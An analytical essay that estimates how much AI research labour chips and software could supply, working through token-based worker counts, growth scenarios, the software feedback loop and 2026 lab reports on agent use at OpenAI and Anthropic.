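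The token method's figure of 7 million workers is 70 times the brain method's 100,000, not around 500 times as Epoch AI says. If the brain method also counts eight-hour days, as the token method does, it gives 350,000 workers and the gap falls to 20-fold. That is still large, but well within the uncertainty of Epoch AI's estimate.

The estimate that OpenAI's models write 19 trillion tokens a day may be too high. Epoch AI found it plausible because Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that Google's published totals very likely include the text its models read as well as the text they write. If the models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, Google's output in 2025 was only about 4 trillion tokens a day, a fifth of the estimate for OpenAI.

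The other reason is cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025, and 44% of that, about $16 million a day, went to running models. OpenAI charged customers $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. If half of that was gross margin, as Epoch AI guesses for later GPT models, producing 19 trillion tokens a day would have cost OpenAI $95 million a day, six times what it was spending. Cheaper models probably produced many of the tokens, which would explain part of the difference. But $16 million would have covered only about 3 trillion tokens from GPT-5, enough for 400,000 to 4 million workers at the rate from METR's tasks.

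### The count with figures for 2026

We can use more recent data to count the AI workers that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI modelled how fast they could run Kimi K2.6. This open model is about as capable as GPT-5, so we can use GPT-5's token needs for it. Epoch AI calculated how long the chips take to process a request and write the answer, then adjusted the results to fit 111 measured runs of a closely related model.

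How many AI workers the chips could run depends heavily on how much text the model has to keep in context. The right-hand column below converts Epoch AI's results into numbers of AI workers, at 0.8 to 8 million tokens per worker per day.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
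| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 5 to 54 million |

An ordinary question to a chatbot belongs in the top row. An agent working through a large program or many scientific papers is closer to the lower two rows, so the same chips can run far fewer AI researchers than the top row suggests. The table also assumes that every Blackwell chip runs models rather than trains them.

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX InferenceXv3* that long sessions with agents now make up most of the traffic on chips that run models. More than 95% of what the model reads in these sessions is text it has already processed, and the chips can store the results. The chips should therefore handle long sessions somewhat better than the table implies, since Epoch AI treated each request as new. Raw token totals are also a poor guide to work done, because they may include the same page hundreds of times.

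Actual use was well below the top of the table. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a newsletter, that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. If the models write one token for every eight they read, they write about 48 trillion a day, enough for 6 to 60 million AI workers. If they read 25 tokens for each one they write, the range is 2 to 21 million. Worldwide use in 2026 may therefore have equalled no more AI workers than Epoch AI's median for OpenAI alone in 2025, which also suggests that the earlier figure was too high.

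We can also apply the conversion to a single company. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including about a million output tokens per employee per day. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per worker per day, that output would be equivalent to adding 11,000 to 106,000 people. The upper figure would mean that AI had more than doubled Meta's workforce, which is hard to believe. Much of what agents write is probably never used, or helps with work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

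Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run agents 4.6-fold. If OpenAI kept its share of the world's chips and its models needed as many tokens per task as before, the estimated 7 million AI workers it could run in 2025 would have become 18 to 32 million. The lower estimate of 400,000 to 4 million, based on OpenAI's costs, would have become roughly 1 to 18 million.

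### How much reasoning a task takes

All these updates keep the number of tokens per task fixed, but that number may well rise as AI takes on harder work. Since late 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the first systems to match the best human experts may rely on so much reasoning that only a few can run. Chan and colleagues estimated 2 to 200 million workers by assuming that such systems would need no more compute to run than today's, an assumption Greenblatt disputes.

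His example starts from what a developer spends on computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in a year, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches $15 million an hour after three years. Suppose that a top expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI of equal ability costs ten times as much. It also runs for about four hours for every hour that a person works, since it takes no nights or weekends off:

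$15 million ÷ $3,000 × 4 = 20,000 AI workers

This is a thousandth of 20 million, and closer to the 100,000 systems that MacAskill and Moorhouse start from. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed cost. For tasks GPT-5 could do, Epoch AI estimated that using it to do an hour's worth of human work cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. At $10 an hour instead of $3,000, the same budget would run 6 million AI workers.

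According to Epoch AI, a developer can, within limits, reach the same performance with less training and more reasoning per task, or the reverse, and a tenfold change in one makes up for roughly a tenfold change in the other. Worker counts based on training compute can therefore be much too high. If a developer reaches expert level with a tenth of the training and ten times the reasoning, it has a tenth of the chips and each worker needs ten times as much compute, so it can run only a hundredth as many workers. The first developer to reach a new level of ability will often be in this position, because it can add reasoning immediately, while a larger training run takes months.

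Greenblatt does not expect the scarcity to last. GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and roughly as capable, which he estimates is a 20-fold improvement in efficiency per year. He thinks using AI to do AI research could make the next such improvement faster. If efficiency improved 50-fold in a year, 20,000 workers would become a million. In a later comment, he suggests the scarcity might last three months or less, but the number of workers would have to grow 50-fold in that time to reach a million.

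A developer might also choose not to run the most expensive systems, or to use them for only a few problems. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagines expert-level AI that costs ten times as much as a person, and weaker AI that costs a hundredth as much as a person. One expert-level AI worker would then cost as much as a thousand weaker ones. The weaker ones might be better value for checking code or searching the literature, but a thousand of them may not produce one good idea.

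### The share of chips left for research

A company uses only some of its chips to run AI researchers. Dean made a rough guess at how the leading company would divide its computing power in 2026 and at the end of 2027, when companies in the *AI 2027* scenario are racing to automate AI research.

| Use of computing power | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
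| Serving customers | 28% | 13% |
| Research experiments | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 4% | 6% |
| Monitoring other AI systems | 2% | 4% |

Even in Dean's scenario about automated research, running the AI researchers takes up only 6% of the computing power. Dean keeps the share low because a company that ran many more of them would have too little left for their experiments.

The counts are much lower if AI researchers get only a small share of the chips. Epoch AI's 7 million workers would occupy 44% of OpenAI's chips. Dean's guess for AI researchers' share in 2025 is 3%, which would be enough for about 480,000 workers. That is almost fifty times the staff of all the frontier laboratories, but only about 4% of the world's researchers. Greenblatt's 20,000 expert-level workers would use the company's whole computing budget, and a 6% share would run 1,200.

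In other sciences, most AI labour would come from the chips that serve customers, because biologists and engineers buy their AI from the companies that develop it. They compete for those chips with all other AI users. Epoch AI expects demand to outgrow supply. If it does, the largest models would cost more to use, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones. Drug companies could probably afford the higher price, but many university departments could not.

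## How fast the supply of AI labour could grow

The supply of AI labour grows when companies install more chips and when each AI worker needs less computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to run each AI worker falls tenfold a year, while inference compute, the total computing power available for running models, grows 2.5-fold a year. Together these would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a 20-fold rise takes about eleven months, compared with 76 years at 4% a year, which is roughly how fast human research effort grows.

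### Running costs

The tenfold figure comes from prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5 that scored 64.8% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. By early 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that scores 73%, cost about $0.04 per million tokens to run. The price fell 500-fold in a little over two years, or about 15-fold a year, so tenfold is a cautious rounding for this pair of models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also published by the research institute Forethought, cites an informal analysis in which the cost of a given performance halved every 3.6 months, which also comes to tenfold a year.

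However, a token can get cheaper even if the model needs just as many operations to produce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a dollar spent on new chips buys 1.35 times as many operations each year as the year before. They measure inference compute in operations, so their 2.5-fold growth figure already includes this improvement, and using the full price fall to measure efficiency counts it twice. Dividing the price fall by 1.35 leaves a 7.4-fold yearly gain in efficiency and a population that grows 19-fold. Part of the price fall may also reflect thinner profit margins, which don't increase the number of AI workers.

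For the same reasons, Forethought treats the price trend as an overestimate of software progress. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level has halved about every eight months, but this probably understates progress because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Forethought chooses an estimate between the two, in which efficiency doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year, for both training and running models. At that rate, the AI population would grow tenfold a year instead of 25-fold.

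MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a theoretical argument for the tenfold figure. Effective training compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, grows by more than tenfold a year, and they say that doubling it very roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. But their own footnote implies a smaller saving. The most efficient recipe scales model size and training text together, so a model half the size costs half as much to run but only a quarter as much to train. On this rule, running costs would fall with the square root of effective training compute, so halving them would take a fourfold gain. A tenfold gain would make models 3.2 times cheaper to run, and the AI population would grow about eightfold a year.

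The same footnote also cites experiments with a simple board game, in which ten times more training cut the computing needed during play by a factor of 15. That would support the main text's tenfold figure, but the square-root rule comes from language models, which are much closer to the systems in question. Eightfold is not necessarily right either, because engineers can also make a model cheaper to run without changing how they train it, for example by storing its parameters less precisely. But the theory does not support tenfold, so that figure rests on the price data alone.

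### The growth of the chip stock

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that inference compute, the computing power used to run models, grows 2.5-fold a year. They start from the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Inference compute would grow equally fast if companies kept dividing their chips between training and running models in the same proportion. As a check, they note that the revenue of large AI companies was growing two- to threefold a year. Doubling revenue and multiplying by the 1.35-fold improvement in chips gives 2.7-fold growth.

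More recent data suggest that this was about right or slightly low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. For the latest year, Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew 2.6-fold but the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, so counting operations may understate what new hardware adds.

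The table combines four estimates of the fall in running costs with the older and the higher estimate of chip growth.

| Basis for the fall in running costs | Fall per year | AI population, if compute grows 2.5-fold | AI population, if compute grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token prices | 10-fold | 25-fold | 33-fold |
| Token prices, without the gain from better chips | 7.4-fold | 19-fold | 24-fold |
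| Forethought's estimate of efficiency | 4-fold | 10-fold | 13-fold |
| Square-root rule | 3.2-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold |

These estimates differ by a factor of four, but even the lowest is far faster than human research effort has ever grown. A 20-fold rise would take ten months at the highest rate and 17 months at the lowest.

### The scenarios

MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch four scenarios rather than simply extending the 25-fold rate. Two cover the coming decade, one with a software feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement and one without. The other two cover the decade after AI reaches parity with human researchers. The first five columns below come from their tables, with all figures given as growth per year. The last column applies the square-root rule to the same inputs.

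| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Inference compute | AI research effort | Effort under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 25-fold | 8-fold |
| Next decade, no feedback loop | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 6-fold |
| Next decade, feedback loop | 2.5-fold | 8-fold | 2.5-fold | 50-fold | 11-fold |
| After parity, conservative | none | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
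| After parity, aggressive | 2-fold | 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 25-fold | 8-fold |

Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent. In the conservative case, algorithmic efficiency rises 10,000-fold over the decade and inference compute 1,000-fold, so research effort rises ten million-fold. The table gives this figure, but a later passage gives "ten billion-fold", which is a thousand times too high. The web edition still had both figures in August 2026. In the scenario with a feedback loop, the table gives a total of 10¹⁷ and the text gives 10¹⁶. The table is right here too, because effective training compute rises 10⁷-fold without the loop, the loop multiplies that by 10⁶, and inference compute multiplies it by another 10⁴.

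A more serious problem is that the conservative case makes a generous assumption about algorithms. For the coming decade without a feedback loop, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that algorithms improve in step with the size of training runs. Training runs grew 4.5-fold a year while algorithms improved threefold, so each further tenfold increase in training compute should improve algorithms 5.4-fold, which is how they arrive at a twofold yearly gain. In the conservative case after parity, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year even though training compute does not grow and there is still no feedback loop. By the rule used for the earlier decade, algorithms would not improve, and research effort would grow only as fast as inference compute, which doubles each year.

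Some evidence supports the link between algorithms and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in the main training run has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and 1.5-fold at small scales. If some algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, progress should slow once the runs stop growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that the world would by then have twice as much research effort, which ought to produce better algorithms, but the scenario leaves out that kind of feedback.

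The conclusion is robust to an error in converting training gains into workers, but not to an end of algorithmic progress. With the square-root rule, research effort in the conservative case would still rise about 100,000-fold in ten years, more than the 10,000-fold that MacAskill and Moorhouse think would bring a century of progress in a decade. If algorithmic progress ended and effort only doubled each year, it would rise about 1,000-fold in ten years and fall short of that figure.

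### How much room for slower growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse also claim that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research labour would still grow far faster than before. This is true if one compares annual percentages, as they do to get their multiple of 600. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which is six times the growth rate of human research labour.

But if the exponential growth of AI effort slowed by a factor of 100, AI effort would double in about 21 years instead of eleven weeks. That is growth of 3.3% a year, slightly slower than the growth of human research effort. Doubling time is surely the better measure here, and by that measure a slowdown by a factor of 82 would already bring its growth down to the human rate. A hundredfold slowdown would be extraordinary, however. The AI population would still double about 50 times faster than human research effort if it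 grew eightfold a year, and about 18 times faster if it doubled each year.

### Smarter workers, not only more of them

The calculation so far assumes that each AI worker's ability stays fixed and that every improvement goes into running more of them. Developers do not usually use improvements this way. As Forethought notes, OpenAI used efficiency gains to make GPT-3.5 cheaper, but GPT-4, which could do new things, caused much more excitement, and most of AI's recent economic importance has come from new abilities. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that research effort will grow faster than the AI population. They point out that human researchers differ little in brain size or years of education, but in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues.

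They also suggest raising the 25-fold rate to 75-fold, arguing that improvements made after the main training run add another threefold gain each year. This increase is harder to accept because the cheap Llama model in their price comparison had already gone through such post-training, so the tenfold price fall includes some of the gain. Many of the improvements also work by letting the model reason for longer, which makes each task more expensive to run, so they may well make the AI workers better without increasing their number.

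It can be misleading to treat a gain in effective compute as an equal gain in workers, because part of the gain may go into making each AI system faster or more capable. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* cites a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain from better software would give a thousand times more copies, each thinking four times faster and each considerably more capable. For example, 30,000 AI systems that match the top experts and think at 30 times human speed would become 30 million more capable systems that think at 120 times human speed. The total amount of thinking would rise 4,000-fold, and the rest of the gain would go into ability. Forethought puts little faith in the specific numbers.

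The growth rate might be too high for research, because the tenfold price fall applies to tasks that AI could already do in 2022, and answering exam questions is not research. Greenblatt expects harder tasks to need long reasoning, which may make them expensive at first. Forethought considers the possibility that the first systems to automate AI research will need to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second. Ten million such systems would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

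Suppose the cost of any given task falls tenfold a year, but each year's most valuable research tasks take five times as much computing as the previous year's. If inference compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of AI workers on old tasks grows 25-fold a year. The number on the hardest feasible tasks grows fivefold if the tenfold fall in cost applies to them too, and halves if it does not. None of these numbers is the growth rate of research effort, which depends on how much the harder work is worth. The 25-fold rate most plausibly describes growth after AI has learned to do a given kind of research, so the number of AI workers at that point matters more than MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument implies.

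### Money and power

Three of the four scenarios have inference compute growing 10,000-fold in a decade. If the number of operations a dollar buys keeps growing 1.35-fold a year, it will rise about 20-fold over that decade, so spending would have to rise 500-fold. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025. A 500-fold increase would bring that one company's spending to $6.5 trillion a year, about a fifth of the current output of the United States. The conservative scenario needs a 50-fold increase, to $650 billion a year, which is easier to imagine.

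The larger sum may be possible if AI itself makes the economy much bigger. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though they still get most of their money from investors. If economic output does not grow quickly enough, AI developers could run out of money before they reach the physical limits.

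MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to hit limits on electrical power after growing another 10,000-fold, probably well within a decade. Shortages of chips or training data might stop this growth sooner. They assume inference compute grows by the same factor, although it relies on the same power stations and chip factories. Local opposition is already slowing data centre construction in places. At least 20 American projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

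### The software feedback loop

Better software can increase the supply of AI labour without new power stations. If AI systems can do AI research, they can find algorithms that let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which can then improve the algorithms further. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for the extreme case, in which progress keeps getting faster on a fixed stock of chips.

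Whether this happens depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Forethought gives the example of an artificial researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, the second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In this idealised model, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though real progress would run into physical limits first.

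Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling takes less or more than twice as much research as the last. Forethought measures this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below, though the slowdown can be gentle. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* is instead 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five.

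Forethought estimates *r* by comparing past efficiency gains with the growth in human research that produced them. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought puts *r* at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for capability gains that these efficiency measures miss. But past researchers also had growing amounts of computing power for their experiments, which may explain much of their success. Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the supply of chips is fixed.

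That range lies on both sides of the dividing line, and the step that lowers it rests on judgement rather than measurement, so it is hard to improve much on MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of a roughly even chance that progress accelerates. Forethought's later paper gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgements about what would follow full automation of AI research, so they don't measure how strong the loop is today.

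### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if human labour and computing power from outside did not grow. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve in response to research effort, how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than one.

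The estimate of how algorithms respond to research comes from comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so tripling research effort seems to produce a tripling of efficiency. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to that score. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point, compounded.

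Nobody has measured how much each point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the required 15%, which would have produced a roughly tenfold gain.

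The true return is probably lower than 9%, because people tend to overestimate such gains and AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. But 9% is an average, so the latest return could be higher. For example, if productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four points would have added about 19%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing.

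The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, one of them as high as tenfold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold while research inputs triple, the returns to research are about twice what they assume, and the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would mean lower returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Two members of the group, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

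This result is compatible with Forethought's, because Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much current AI adds to the work of human researchers, while Forethought considers what would happen once AI did all of that work. At that point, doubling AI's efficiency could double the research workforce, a much larger effect than it would have today. The feedback loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but strong enough later, even if the difficulty of finding new algorithms did not change.

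Fast growth does not depend on the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI can advance rapidly without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. The 25-fold estimate requires only that chips and software keep improving as they have, with people doing most of the work. The feedback loop matters more for whether that rate could rise, or be sustained once growth in the chip stock slows. In August 2025 METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) 8%.

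Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it for long. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two steps each take half the computing, cutting one of them a thousandfold only reduces the total by about half, and further savings then depend on the other step. Some parts also have a ceiling. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding.

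They also think an acceleration is more likely in narrow skills than in broad ones, at least at first. Algorithms are relatively easy to test, because a researcher can run a new version and see whether it works, and so is much of mathematics and programming. AI systems might become extremely good at such work, including improving their own algorithms, without getting much better at choosing a research question in biology or interpreting an ambiguous experiment. In that case, the supply of labour for AI research could grow 25-fold a year or more while the supply for most other sciences grew far more slowly.

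## What laboratories measured in 2026

Until recently, anyone estimating AI research labour had to work from data on chips, prices or tokens. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish counts of the AI agents working in their own laboratories. Each company chose what to count, did the counting itself and used AI to judge some of the results. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

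### Running time at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most direct count. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves. The ratio had been below one before June, so it at least tripled in about eleven weeks. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rate of 25-fold a year, it would have doubled in that time.

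Much of this growth came from people taking up a new tool. At the start of the year, the median researcher made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. More researchers also ran four or more agents at once. This kind of growth slows once everyone is directing as many agents as they can keep track of, so it is a poor guide to the next several years.

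Running time also does not measure the labour supplied. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays to 24.8 hours of running time for every eight-hour human day, and several agents can run at once. In one of those hours, an agent might finish what would take a person all day, wait 50 minutes for a program to end, or write code that the researcher throws away. If three agents each spend an hour on the same fault and one of them finds it, the count rises by three hours for one repair.

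Spending is no more reliable as a measure. At Epoch AI's figure of $1 to $10 for an hour's worth of human work, $600 a day per researcher would buy each one the daily work of 8 to 75 people. OpenAI does not claim to get that much work from its spending.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easy and harder tasks. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required someone to step in at least once. The results exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which probably include much of the open-ended work.

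OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. In January most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. Counting text understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for a project takes thousands of lines. Even so, OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

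Based on these measurements, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for agent use.

### Code, agents and ratings at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If anything, the 80% figure is too low, because the company's method of tracing authorship misses some of Claude's work and other software automatically generates part of the remaining code.

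However, the share of code that AI writes differs from its share of research labour, and some of that code would not exist without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. As with AlphaFold, counting all of that time overstates the AI's contribution, because Anthropic would probably not have assigned someone to the job for that long.

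Anthropic's September figures include a count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August on the company's most-used internal platform (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). If they ran around the clock, they supplied 90,000 agent-workdays a day. Even if Anthropic had 10,000 people in research, the estimate for all frontier laboratories together, that would be nine agent-workdays per person, or three times OpenAI's ratio. Anthropic's researchers may use agents that much more, but it is at least as likely that the two companies count differently, for instance in how they treat an agent waiting for an experiment to finish.

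The third figure comes from rating tasks by AI involvement. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The scale, also from Epoch AI, runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI takes a general instruction and does most of the task from start to finish while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

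*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, so Anthropic's model was rating its own contribution.

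The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a moderate underlying change, because the measure counts only tasks that reach a threshold. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a small improvement would have brought them all up to it. The 26% is also a poor guide by itself to how much more research gets done. If those tasks took no human time and the rest went no faster, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work at level 3, or smaller, because supervising takes time.

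### From merged code to researcher output

Anthropic also reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, works out what it would imply for a researcher's total output. He starts with a standard economic formula in which code and all other research work are both needed and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other:

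gain in researcher output = (gain in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with anything else. The gain is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula fixes the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another, at 1. Nobody knows the true value for code and other research work, so Kwa tries a range. In the general version, with *g* for the gain in code per hour of coding, *s* for the elasticity and *b* for the original share of time spent coding:

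gain in researcher output = [*b* × *g*^(*s* − 1) + (1 − *b*)]^(1 ÷ (*s* − 1))

For each elasticity, he finds the hourly gain that would produce an eightfold rise in code if researchers divided their time sensibly.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
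| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

When code is of little use without other work, researchers spend more time on that other work, so coding must have become extremely fast to yield eight times as much code. When code can replace other work, researchers code nearly all day, and a much smaller hourly gain is enough. The two effects almost cancel. Kwa attributes this to luck, because the result is most stable when output rises about 7.4-fold, close to the eightfold rise in code.

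The gain is far more sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. The simple formula gives a gain of 1.9 if that share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about the 50% figure, which is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable.

Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the gain falls to about 2. Researchers may also write code of little value because writing it has become easy or enjoyable. After these allowances, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

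His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one measure. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold than to eightfold. Kwa's simple formula would then give a 1.6-fold gain. Rush also doubts whether the count covers the right people, since it averages over everyone who contributed code in the past year. Anthropic could settle part of this by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

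Surveys cannot settle how much AI raises researchers' productivity. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median of 130 answers, and Anthropic expects it is too high. In METR's trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less capable tools than Anthropic's staff had, and less experience with them, but their error shows how unreliable such impressions can be.

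Kwa's figure measures researcher speed, so a gain of 2.5 is equivalent to everyone at the laboratory working 2.5 times as fast. Because of the duplication penalty, this is worth more than adding 1.5 people per researcher. It does not mean that AI progress is 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. In April Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two, which Kwa considers consistent with his estimate.

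### Easy improvements and hard ones

Kwa treats AI as something that makes people faster. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, consider agents that search for improvements on their own. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can only reach the lower branches. People are slower and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is

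λe^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

where λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low branches, where both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose agents are capable of finding 30% of the possible improvements to a program. For each $1,000 spent, people find about 1% of all the remaining improvements, and agents find about 10% of the remaining ones they are capable of finding.

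| Amount spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $13,500 | 22% | 13% |
| $34,000 | 29% | 29% |
| $68,000 | 30% | 49% |

Agents are far ahead of people at low levels of spending, but the two are level at $34,000, and spending more on agents after that adds almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first $13,500 on agents and the rest on people, because beyond that point an extra dollar yields more when spent on human work. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work on a well-optimised algorithm, though elsewhere in the same note they say a month. On either estimate, running the agent twice does not double the improvement.

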